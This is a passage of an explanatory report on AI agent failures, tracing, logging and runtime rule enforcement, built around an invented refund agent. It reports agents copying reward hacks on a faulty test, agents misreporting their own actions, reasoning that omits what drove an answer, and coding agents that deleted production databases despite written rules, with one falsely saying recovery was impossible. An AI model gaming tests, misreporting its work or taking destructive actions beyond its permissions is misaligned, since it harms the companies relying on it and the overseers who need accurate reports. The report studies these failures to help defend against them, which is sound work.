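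In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) reused 1,048 of the traces and added 780 others to look for errors that did not decide the outcome. They found at least one in 54.3% of the successful runs and 75.2% of the failed ones. Failed tool use and inappropriate actions were the most common types. Agents often corrected or worked around their own errors, but they passed on 17.6% unrepaired, and a fellow agent with no managing role repaired only 1.4%.

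To see whether these errors mattered, the team replayed runs from the point of the error, either unchanged or with that one step corrected. In one framework, MetaGPT, 1% of the failed runs succeeded when replayed unchanged, compared with 47.2% when the step was corrected. Correction clearly helped in four of the seven set-ups, but in the other three any effect was too small to distinguish from chance. An error in the middle of a run is therefore worth investigating even when the result looks right, though its importance depends on the system.

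Newer models still rarely check one another. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent represented a different person or organisation and held information that the others could not see. The researchers found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim by going back to a source. One lead agent filed a report citing "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of them itself. In another task, a security agent flagged a malicious software package, but the release agent shipped it.

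Scores based on the final result missed many of these failures. In one dispute over a service contract, both sides filed matching $24,000 settlements that passed all ten outcome checks, even though the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the fault. Shekkizhar and colleagues relied partly on automated tagging and make no claims about how often each failure occurs. But their finding suggests that if one of the retailer's agents wrongly reports that a kettle arrived broken, the payment agent is unlikely to check the photograph.

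### Cheating that spreads between agents

Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examined whether agents pick up this behaviour from one another. Vaid fixed the designs and predictions of the 17 experiments in advance. The experiments covered 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once for every round in which it submitted work.

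Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed that test. Under the instructions, agents were not allowed to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and they had to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. An agent cheated if it made the test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

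Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of earlier submissions, which software labelled "accepted" or "rejected". In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% cheated. A follow-up experiment traced the increase to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who did not receive it.

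Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

| Situation | Share that cheated | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The file adds that an audit reversed the acceptance | 68% | 96% with the acceptance left in place |
| An AI reviewer has rejected nearly every cheat | 34% | |
| A new problem in the same conversation, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% | 32% after an empty file |
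| A new problem for a fresh agent that has only the first agent's notes | 39% | 32% after an empty file |
| An honest teammate posts a warning about an accepted cheat | 82% | 20% when the cheat has no label |

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let agents see the code of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. After three rounds, cheating reached 30% when honest agents stayed silent and 12% when they posted warnings. Cheating did not spread on a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

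An accepted cheat may lead agents to think cheating is allowed, or it may just show them how to pass the test. The experiments that changed only the label support the first explanation, since agents copied identical code much more often when the file marked it as accepted. But seeing how to pass the test seems to matter too, because many agents copied code marked as rejected.

Models differed widely in how often they copied cheating. After seeing one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 agents cheated 86% of the time, up from 9%. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate rose from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It is too early to treat resistance to copying as a property of one company's models, because Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cites another 2026 experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

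All the tasks involved programming with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The rate of first cheats in ordinary use is unknown. The results still suggest a risk for the retailer if its agents can read past cases. If one agent gets around the policy and the system marks the case "resolved", later agents may copy the workaround. Testing each agent on its own would not reveal the problem.

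### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations and customers. The agent was Cursor, a code editor's assistant, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. There are two first-hand accounts of the incident: *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, and *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab for Railway, the company's hosting provider.

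The damage depended on a chain of conditions:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume and did not ask anyone first.
2. Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's own project rules warned against destructive actions, but only as text for the model to read.
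3. A token that gave access to Railway was stored in a file unrelated to the task, and the agent could open that file.
4. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also delete stored data.
5. The volume that the agent chose held production data. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.
6. Railway's programming interface carried out the deletion at once and without asking for confirmation. The same action on Railway's website had a 48-hour delay during which customers could undo it.
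7. The deletion also took away PocketOS's access to its recent backups.

According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds. A token limited to domains would have prevented it, and a 48-hour delay would have let PocketOS reverse it. The seventh condition turned the deletion into a long outage but did not cause the deletion itself. The agent's explanation is weaker evidence than the rest, because a model's account of why it acted may not match the actual cause.

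Crane restored the service from a three-month-old backup. The rental businesses had no record of recent bookings when customers arrived to collect cars that Saturday. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data.

Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer is "back up with all their data". 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that Crane also confirmed the restoration. Little or no data seems to have been permanently lost, though the deletion did cause disruption. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API.

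The two accounts differ on tokens and backups. Crane writes that every Railway token had full authority. Abdelwahab lists narrower types, including tokens limited to a single project, but concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the choice clear. Both agree that this token had far more power than its job required.

Crane wrote that Railway kept backups in the same volume as the data, so both disappeared together. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also keeps separate offsite copies, and that the deletion made backups look unavailable. The recovery supports Railway's claim that a copy survived, but PocketOS could not see or use that copy that Saturday.

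Secondary reports are less reliable on the basic facts. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic, while 6abc attributes it to Railway. Both first-hand accounts make clear that Cursor, Anthropic and Railway had separate roles. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says the agent found an Amazon Web Services key, but both first-hand accounts identify a Railway token.

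### Other reported deletions

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that an agent from Replit, a coding platform, had deleted a production database during a freeze on changes. The details come mainly from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive publicly acknowledged the deletion and apologised. As with PocketOS, the agent had access to live data, and only written instructions restricted its actions. The agent also told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version would not work, but he tried it and recovered the data.

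The evidence for some later cases is weaker. In October 2026, Landymore (2026) wrote in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that an agent had "reportedly" deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* adds that it had access to the production server. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* concerns Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and apparently rests on one developer's account. If the reports are accurate, both incidents fit the same pattern of broad access and fast, destructive action, but the reports do not establish the chain of causes the way the PocketOS accounts do.

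### Deciding which failures matter most

Failure mode and effects analysis is a method for ranking possible failures before they happen. The US military described it in 1949, and other industries, including carmaking, later adopted it. A team lists each failure mode with its causes and effects, then rates it from 1 to 10 on three scales:

- Severity is how much harm the failure would do.
- Likelihood is how often its cause is expected to occur.
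- Detectability is how hard it would be to catch the failure before it does harm, so 10 is the worst score.

The traditional method multiplies the ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. The ratings below are invented for the refund agent, assuming its only safeguard is a limit on repeated tool calls.

| Failure | Assumed frequency | Severity | Likelihood | Detectability | Product |
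|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent repeats an order lookup until the harness stops it | 20 times a day | 2 | 8 | 1 | 16 |
| The agent confirms a $42 refund that it never made | Twice a day | 4 | 6 | 7 | 168 |
| A prompt change makes the agent approve every request for a day | Once in two years | 9 | 2 | 6 | 108 |

The most frequent failure ranks last because it does little harm and the harness catches it. False confirmations rank first, mainly because customers may wait days before they complain. Comparing confirmation emails with payment records every day could reduce the detectability rating from 7 to 2 and the product from 168 to 48, even if the agent made just as many mistakes.

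The product of the ratings can also mislead, because the ratings only show an order. A severity of 8 is not necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 4. Two false confirmations a day would leave customers about $31,000 short over a year (2 × $42 × 365). The faulty prompt could cost up to $200,000 in a day, or up to $100,000 a year when spread over two years. Ranking by the product therefore puts the cheaper failure first. The car industry's 2019 handbook replaced the product with a lookup table that gives the most weight to severity.

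Detectability also depends on whether there is time to act. Everyone at PocketOS could see that the database was gone, but by then it was too late to prevent any harm, so the failure would rate poorly for detectability. Another weakness of the analysis in such cases is that it usually considers one failure at a time. A team might have rated a stray token, an over-powerful token and an instant delete command as three modest problems without noticing the harm they could cause together.

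### Why incident collections cannot give failure rates

Likelihood is often the hardest rating to justify, and it is tempting to estimate it from public collections of incidents. The AI Incident Database, for example, bases its PocketOS entry on three reports. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) combined this database with another public collection, for a total of 3,754 records before deduplication, and used them to classify failures between people and agents.

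Incident collections can't be used to calculate a failure rate because they don't record the number of runs in which a failure could have happened. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The failure rate would be about 1 in 5,300 if those cases came from a million runs, but about 1 in 5.3 million if they came from a billion.

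The number of recorded failures is also unreliable. Both public collections depend on media reports, which favour dramatic cases and well-known companies. Reporters are more likely to cover a deleted database than a $42 refund that never arrives. Silent failures may be missing altogether, and companies have reasons not to disclose the failures they find. A rise in recorded incidents could mean that agents are failing more often, that more people are using them or that journalists are more interested.

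*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified user complaints and found that 10.3% were about agents misreporting their own actions. In one, a user discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting otherwise. The 10.3% is a share of complaints, and users can complain only about the false reports they discover.

Collections of incidents are more useful for finding out what can go wrong than for estimating how often it will. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* checked its classification against 23 further incidents, and all of them fitted the existing categories. A retailer could use these categories to decide which failures to test for, but would need its own tests and records to estimate how likely each one is.

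## What must be recorded to explain what a system did?

A company's own records can show how often its agent fails, and they are also the main way to explain a particular failure. After a wrong refund, staff may want to know what happened, why the system allowed it and why the model initiated it. Good records can show almost completely what happened. They can also show why the system allowed the refund if they include the rules and permissions in force at the time. They give only clues about why the model initiated it, because that depends on a vast number of calculations inside the model that ordinary logs don't capture.

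### What a trace contains

A trace is the time-ordered record of a run. It is made up of spans, each covering one timed step, such as a model call or a tool call. The span for the whole run contains the spans for its steps, and if a tool calls another service, that service's span sits inside the tool's. Each span has its own identifier, the identifier of the span that contains it, and an identifier shared by the whole trace. These identifiers let software rebuild the order of events even if the steps ran on different machines.

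If agents do not pass the shared identifier to one another, engineers have to reconstruct the run. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which five agents each write a separate log. Engineers can trace a wrong answer to the step that caused it, such as a faulty tool call or a request sent to the wrong agent, but they must join the logs to follow a request across agents.

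The identifiers only give the trace its structure. To explain a wrong refund, staff also need the contents of each step.

| What to record | What staff can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Start time, duration and status of each step | The order of events, delays and retries |
| Inputs and outputs of each model call | Where a wrong amount or order number first appeared |
| Arguments and result of each tool call | Whether the tool returned bad data or the model misused good data |
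| The acting user and the permission used | On whose authority the agent paid |
| Each rule check, with its inputs, verdict and any human approver | Why the system allowed the payment |
| Versions of the model, harness, prompt, tools and rules | What changed between the good runs and the bad ones |
| A copy or version number of each retrieved document | Which return policy the agent had in front of it |

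The identity of the user an agent is acting for is easy to lose. If the agent makes every payment through one shared account, the payment system's log will show only that account. The trace therefore has to link each payment to the customer who requested it and to the permission the agent used.

A trace should also record both the model that the harness requested and the one that responded, because a vendor can point an existing model name to a newer release. Zhu and Pu (2026) excluded GLM-5.2 from their study, *TelemetrySuffBench*, because the identity it returned varied from request to request.

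### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open project that provides vendor-neutral software and formats for telemetry, the data programs emit about their own operation. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets common names for the parts of an agent's run so that different monitoring products can read the same trace. For example, `invoke_agent` marks an agent's run, `chat` a model call and `execute_tool` a tool call.

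The type of operation and the model's provider are the only fields always required on the span for an agent's run. Others, such as the agent's version, are required when available. The system instructions, messages and tool definitions are opt-in, and messages are likely to contain personal data, according to the conventions. A trace with the default settings may therefore show which model ran and how much text it processed, but none of the text itself. The agent span also has no field for the permission behind an action or the version of the rules that allowed it, so the retailer would have to add its own.

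OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 so that they could develop at their own pace (Datadog, 2026). On 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release (Wang, 2026). Version 1.37 had already replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search for the new name would miss older traces (Greptime, 2026).

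Compatibility claims also need checking. Groves, an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, has described teams that believed they were following version 1.37 but were sending older or non-standard data.

Vendors are adopting the format anyway. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic added OpenTelemetry trace export to its Claude platform in October as a public beta. Supporting each new agent framework still takes a lot of engineering time. *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (OpenTelemetry, 2026) describes a trial in which a team of agents writes the instrumentation code and engineers review it.

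### A trace of one wrong refund

In an invented case, the retailer has added a rule check between the agent and the payment system. A customer who bought a kettle for $42 and a toaster for $38 writes that the kettle arrived broken. The agent refunds $80. In this shortened trace, spans B to G are nested inside span A.

| Span | Start | Step | Recorded contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10:02:00 | Agent run | Customer 5518; agent version 14; prompt version 31 |
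| B | 10:02:00 | Model call | Input: "The kettle in order 7731 arrived broken." Output: request to look up order 7731 |
| C | 10:02:02 | Order lookup, version 3.2 | Result: item "kettle", amount 80, items in order 2 |
| D | 10:02:03 | Model call | Output: request to refund $80 on order 7731 |
| E | 10:02:05 | Rule check, rule set 12 | Order belongs to customer: yes. Amount within $100: yes. Verdict: allow |
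| F | 10:02:05 | Refund payment | Permission: refunds up to $100. Result: $80 paid |
| G | 10:02:07 | Model call | Final message: "Your $80 refund is on its way." |

Staff can start from the payment and work backwards. The payment system paid the amount the agent had requested. The rule check allowed the request because the order belonged to the customer, the amount was under $100, and rule set 12 did not compare the refund with the price of the broken item.

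The figure 80 first appears in the result of the order lookup, next to the word "kettle". Version 3.2 of the lookup tool had gone live that morning. Traces from the day before, under version 3.1, show the item's price in that field, but version 3.2 puts the order total there. Staff can now search for every other run that used version 3.2 on an order with more than one item.

Without the contents, the trace would show seven steps that all finished normally. The failure produced no error status that could trigger an alarm.

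The trace makes it likely that the mislabelled figure led the model to request $80, but the model might have decided to refund the whole order for another reason.

### How well can models find faults in traces?

Reading thousands of traces by hand is impractical, so companies would like language models to do it. Two studies from August 2026 tested how well the models can read traces.

Zhu and Pu generated 312 traces of agents that update a record, such as an order or a support ticket. In 216 of them, one step selects a valid reference to the wrong record. The agent updates that record several steps later, and a final check reports the mismatch. Five models had to decide whether each run had failed and which step introduced the fault.

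With full traces, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 found the step where the failure began in 97.2% of the faulty runs, while the weakest model, Qwen 3.7 Max, found it in 33.8%. The researchers then reduced the traces to metadata, or to the fields that translate directly into OpenTelemetry's generic fields. The models still detected almost every failure, but none found the origin in more than 0.5% of cases. They nearly always identified the later step at which the wrong record changed.

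Removing only the content of the decision, the reference the agent had selected, reduced accuracy to zero for every model. The design partly guarantees this result, because the faulty traces come in pairs that are identical without that content. But the general pattern also held on 218 traces of real failures from other agent systems, where models found the decisive step in 9.6% to 24.3% of cases with full contents and in none with the contents hidden. The low accuracy even with full contents suggests that real failures are much harder to diagnose than the generated ones.

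Some models also name a cause when the evidence doesn't support one. Zhu and Pu gave models traces that fit two origins equally well and told them to answer that the evidence was insufficient in such cases. On the more detailed of these traces, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max still named a single origin every time. Claude Opus 5 did so in 12.5% of cases, and in none when instructed to rule out the alternatives first.

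Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, studied faults in an agent's surroundings rather than in its decisions. They ran five multi-agent applications, including a database assistant and a recruitment assistant, on five inputs each. They ran each input once normally and once with each of ten faults, which produced 275 traces. The faults included broken or slow tools, corrupted results, tasks sent to the wrong agent, and guardrails (checks meant to block certain requests) that let a forbidden request through. All the agents used the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, so that differences between runs would come from the faults. The team then removed all signs of its own interference and asked five models to diagnose the traces.

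| Measure | Range across the five models |
|---|---|
| Right type of fault as the top answer (random guessing: about 9%) | 13.6% to 24.8% |
| Right component as the top answer | 20% to 31% |
| Both right | 8% to 22% |
| Normal runs recognised as normal | 4% to 96% |

DeepSeek-v4-pro had the best score for naming the fault. It listed the right fault among its top three answers in 24 of 25 cases when a tool returned an outright error, but in only one of 25 when a guardrail failed. The failed guardrails had recorded "pass" for requests they should have blocked, and those records look the same as correct passes. Giving the models a normal run of the same input for comparison helped with some faults, raising one model's detection of oversized tool responses by 55 percentage points, but it did not help with failed guardrails.

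This is a reason for the retailer to record the facts that each rule check examined and the version of the rules it applied, as span E does. Someone can then reapply those rules to the same facts and see whether the verdict was right.

Despite the low scores, these faults may be easy to detect by other means. DeepSeek-v4-pro recognised only two of the 25 loops, although each contained at least three identical calls, which a few lines of ordinary code could count. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested such checks. They also left out the strongest commercial models, which might do better.

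### Why replay may not reproduce a run

One kind of replay feeds the recorded model outputs and tool results back through the harness. This repeats the original sequence of events and helps find bugs in the harness. Another kind calls the model again to see whether it makes the same decision, which it often does not.

Models normally choose each piece of text with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. Setting it to zero should remove the randomness, but tiny numerical differences between runs can still change one word and then everything after it. When Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-v4-pro a second time at temperature zero, its top diagnosis changed in 48% of cases, though its overall accuracy stayed within a point. OpenTelemetry's conventions include a field for the seed, a number that some vendors accept to make results more repeatable, but they describe getting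 the same result with a seed only as "more likely".

The rest of the system may have changed too. The vendor may have withdrawn the model, and order 7731 has now been refunded. A replay should therefore use the recorded tool results and a dummy payment tool, because a replay connected to the live system could refund the customer again.

A single rerun proves little, so staff should do many. To test the explanation for the $80 refund, they could repeat the model call in span D 50 times with the original lookup result and 50 times with the figure relabelled "order total". If the agent requests $80 in 45 runs with the old label but only one with the new, the label almost certainly contributed to the error. Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison by replaying multi-agent runs with one step corrected. Such tests give the best available evidence of what a decision depended on, but they don't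 show how the model got from the input to the decision.

### Protecting logs from alteration

An agent should not be able to edit or delete its own log. At PocketOS, a single token was enough to delete the production database and cut the company off from its recent backups. A log stored in the same place could have been lost too. It is safer to send records straight to a separate system that accepts new entries but no changes, and whose credentials the agent can't access.

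A hash chain makes later changes visible. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and finding a different text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. The logging software calculates the fingerprint of each record from the record itself and the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is record number i, hᵢ is its fingerprint, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two texts. If someone edits record 40, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate the chain from record 40 onwards. The retailer can guard against this by regularly sending the latest fingerprint to another organisation, because the forged chain cannot match the copy held there.

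A hash chain can't restore the original record or show that it was accurate or complete. If the harness never logs failed payments, the chain will protect a log that omits them. Comparing the log with the payment system's own records would reveal the gap.

### What full logging costs

Storage is usually the smallest cost. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the median trace contained about 108,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, and the largest about 638,000. At roughly four characters per token, 2,000 median traces a day would take up about 315 gigabytes a year. The refund agent's traces would probably be shorter, since the study looked at teams of agents working on longer tasks.

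Much of this text can be repetition, because the harness sends the whole conversation to the model at every step. If each of ten model calls adds 1,000 tokens, a log that saves every prompt in full will hold 55,000 tokens (1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000), of which only 10,000 are new. Saving each piece of text once and referring to it afterwards avoids the repetition.

Having a model read the traces can cost more than storing them. Zhang and colleagues paid $16.45 to run DeepSeek-v4-pro on 275 full traces and $1.91 to run it on shortened versions with one line per span, and accuracy was similar. At those rates, processing 2,000 traces a day would cost about $120 for full traces and $14 for shortened ones.

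The larger problem is that logs accumulate sensitive information. Refund requests contain names, addresses and sometimes details of a customer's health or family. If the retailer's agent opened a file containing an access token, as the PocketOS agent did, a full trace would also copy the token into a log that many more people may be able to read. The logging software should remove such secrets before it saves anything and keep only the credential's identifier and permissions.

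Removing all the contents would solve the privacy problem, but Zhu and Pu's results show how much diagnostic value would be lost. One compromise is to keep messages and tool results in a separate encrypted store, with few readers and a short retention period, and to keep only references to them in the main trace. Staff can then delete a customer's messages without breaking the hash chain, as long as the chain covers fingerprints of the messages rather than the messages themselves. Short or predictable entries such as phone numbers need a secret value mixed in before fingerprinting, because someone could otherwise guess the number and check its fingerprint. The law may also require some records to be kept for a minimum period.

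### The model's own explanation

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Companies that use a vendor's model often do not receive this text, which might seem to explain why the model chose an action. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed vendors' documentation in May and found that OpenAI provided summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the original text, while some Anthropic models left it out by default.

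Even the original text of a model's reasoning may not mention what influenced the answer. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now long out of date, and they could use the hints without writing anything down, which may be harder on a task with many steps. The experiments still show that reasoning can look complete while omitting something that changed the answer.

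Stated reasoning can be useful for monitoring even if it is unreliable as an explanation. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* notes that reading a model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than looking only at its actions and outputs. A monitor is useful if warning signs appear in the reasoning often enough, but an investigator needs the reasoning to contain the real cause in a particular case. Monitoring is also fragile, as *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes it as a chain of five conditions that must all hold.

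Monitoring also seems to be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening in the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

An apology after an incident is weaker evidence than reasoning recorded at the time of the decision. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent to explain the deletion, the model generated new text from the conversation so far, which included the deletion and the question. Models generally have no separate log of their earlier calculations. A different model given the same transcript could probably write an equally convincing confession to something it had not done. The wording of the question also affects the explanation. Asking "Why did you ignore the rules?" encourages an answer about ignoring rules, even if the real cause was a misleading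 file name.

An agent's apology can still suggest what to check. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A trace could show whether it had looked up which environment the volume belonged to. Repeated runs with a clearer label on the volume could test whether confusion about the environment contributed to the deletion. Support for the agent's claim would come from the trace and the test results rather than from the apology.

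### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activations, the numbers it calculates between input and output. They often use a probe, a small classifier that estimates from these numbers whether, for instance, the model is processing a hidden instruction. In a deployed system, a probe could detect a problem that the model's written reasoning omits. A probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model acted on it. To test that, researchers change the relevant activations and see whether the decision changes, much as the retailer's staff would change the label on the $80.

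A company that uses a model through a vendor's service normally has no access to its activations, so the retailer would depend on the vendor for any such analysis. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, staff could closely reproduce the activations by running the saved text through the same model. They would need the exact model version and the full inputs, which is another reason to record both. Even with the activations, no current tool can reliably give a complete explanation of any given decision by a large model. Interpretability can provide evidence for or against a specific suspicion, such as that a hidden instruction in an attachment led to a payment, but staff usually have to get that suspicion from the trace first.

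## How are rules enforced while a system runs?

A model can ignore a rule in its prompt, as the PocketOS agent did. Runtime policy enforcement puts the rule into separate software, which checks each proposed action before it takes effect and can block it. If the refund agent requests a $150 refund despite a prompt rule against it, this software can still stop the payment.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that a prompt makes bad sequences of actions less likely but does not rule any of them out. Prompt rules are still useful, because an agent that knows the limits will waste less time on requests that the rule-enforcement software refuses. Checks built into the agent's own code are stronger than a prompt, but an agent that can write and run code may be able to bypass them. The harness must also be unable to skip the call to the enforcement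 software, because otherwise a bug in the harness can switch off every rule at once.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose the agent requests a refund for a broken kettle that cost $42. An enforced check would go through six steps:

1. **Interception.** The request goes to a checkpoint instead of the payment system. Only the checkpoint holds the payment system's credentials, so the agent has no other way to pay.
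2. **Identity.** The checkpoint establishes which agent is asking and which customer it is acting for. It takes this from the login session, since the model could get a name wrong or invent one.
3. **Facts.** The checkpoint looks up who placed the order, what the kettle cost and what the retailer has already refunded.
4. **Decision.** The rules return a verdict, which may be to allow the refund, deny it, change it or ask a person.
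5. **Execution.** The checkpoint sends the payment system exactly the request it approved.
6. **Record.** It saves the facts, the verdict and the version of the rules.

How useful the check is depends on the third step. In the earlier example of the $80 refund for a $42 kettle, a checkpoint that used the same faulty lookup tool as the agent would have approved the wrong amount. The checkpoint needs to read the price directly from the order database.

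When refusing a request would end a run, changing the request can let the run continue. The checkpoint could reduce the $80 payment to $42 and let it through. It would also have to notify the model of the change, or the agent might write to the customer that $80 is on its way.

Other designs can do more than allow or deny a request. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six other options: pause the run, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the request, defer it until a condition holds, or roll back an action that has already taken effect.

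### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Many violations involve several actions that are harmless on their own. Reading a confidential file may be fine, and so may sending an email to a supplier, but doing one after the other could leak the file. Kaptein and colleagues therefore define a rule as a function of four inputs:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent, including its registered purpose and owner. P is the path, the steps the run has completed. s\* is the proposed next step, and Σ is shared state, which holds relevant facts about other runs and agents. The rule returns the probability that taking the step would break it. Most practical rules return only 0 or 1.

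The function must be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result, so that an auditor can repeat any decision from the saved inputs. Most rules need only a few running values, such as a step count and whether a person has approved, so the software does not have to reread the whole path at every step.

Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of action. A $100 limit per refund also uses the amount in the proposed step, but not the path or the shared state. The table shows some of the paper's example rules.

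| Rule | Inputs | When software can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a documented purpose, risk class and owner | Agent | Before the run |
| The agent's code and prompt match the registered version | Agent | Before the run |
| The agent runs only during permitted hours | Agent (and the clock) | Before the run |
| The run stays under a maximum number of steps | Path | During the run |
| A privacy check comes before any use of personal data | Path, proposed step | During the run |
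| A high-risk agent gets human approval before any external action | Agent, path, proposed step | During the run |
| An agent that has used data from one side of an information barrier does not deal with the other side | All four | During the run |

Checking a rule only once, at the start of a run, saves time, but the result can become outdated. A run that begins just before closing time may continue after it, and an agent that can modify itself may no longer match its registered version by step 20. Long runs probably need to repeat some of these checks.

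When several rules apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their results into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

If two rules each return 0.3, the combined score is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.51. A system that asks a person whenever the score exceeds 0.5 would stop an action that neither rule would stop alone. The formula gives the true probability of at least one violation only if the violations are independent. Two rules that respond to the same suspicious fact would count it twice.

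The paper presents a conceptual framework and reports no experiments. Two of its authors work at Kyvvu, which sells a product based on the framework. The scores in that product still express severity rather than tested probabilities. The framework also assumes that agents do not plan their way around the rules. Vaid's experiments, in which agents broke an explicit rule to pass a faulty test, suggest this assumption is already doubtful.

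### Five refunds of $90

A customer is owed $450 for a faulty espresso machine. The agent requests $450, and the checkpoint refuses because the limit is $100 per refund. The agent then requests five refunds of $90, and each one passes. This can happen without an attack on the system. The refusal message may even make it more likely, since in some enforcement software it includes an instruction to try again with different arguments.

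The corrected rule has to add up earlier refunds. In readable pseudocode:

```
before refund(order, item, amount):

    customer = owner of the order, from the order database
    if customer is not the person the agent is acting for:
        deny

    lock the customer's refund record

        owed   = price paid for the item
                 minus refunds paid or reserved for that item
        recent = all refunds paid or reserved for this customer
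                 in the past 30 days

        if amount <= 0 or amount > owed:     deny
        else if recent + amount > $100:      ask a person
        else:                                reserve amount, allow

    unlock the record

after refund:
    payment confirmed:   mark the reservation as paid
    payment rejected:    cancel the reservation
    no answer:           keep the reservation until staff check
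```

The first $90 refund passes because the customer has had no recent refunds. The second would bring the total to $180, so it goes to a person for approval. The agent can therefore pay out $90 by itself instead of $450. If approving the rest takes an hour, the software should check again what the retailer still owes before it pays.

Without the lock and the reservation, five simultaneous requests could each read a total of zero and all pass. Kyvvu's product has a similar problem. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss violations when many agents run at once, because its shared state takes a moment to update across agents.

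The total also has to cover every run, because the customer might send five separate emails. Even then, someone with two accounts could receive $90 on each. An honest customer whose $42 kettle and $70 blender both break will have to wait for a clerk, which the old rule did not require.

### Four kinds of control

The retailer could enforce its rules in several ways, which differ mainly in the information they use.

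| Control | What it examines | Five $90 refunds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed permissions | Which tools the agent may use | Allows all five | Ignores amounts and history |
| Rule languages | The details of each request and, in some languages, earlier requests | Stop the second if the rule adds up refunds | Cover only what someone thought to write |
| Information-flow tracking | Where the data in a request came from | Allows all five if the data came from trusted records | Many jobs depend on untrusted data |
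| Model-based judges | The meaning of the action in context | May notice the pattern if shown the earlier refunds | Verdicts can vary, and hostile text can influence them |

Fixed permissions are the simplest method and should come first. An agent without a tool for deleting accounts can't misuse one, however badly it reasons. The other three methods apply to tools that the agent needs.

### What rule languages can stop

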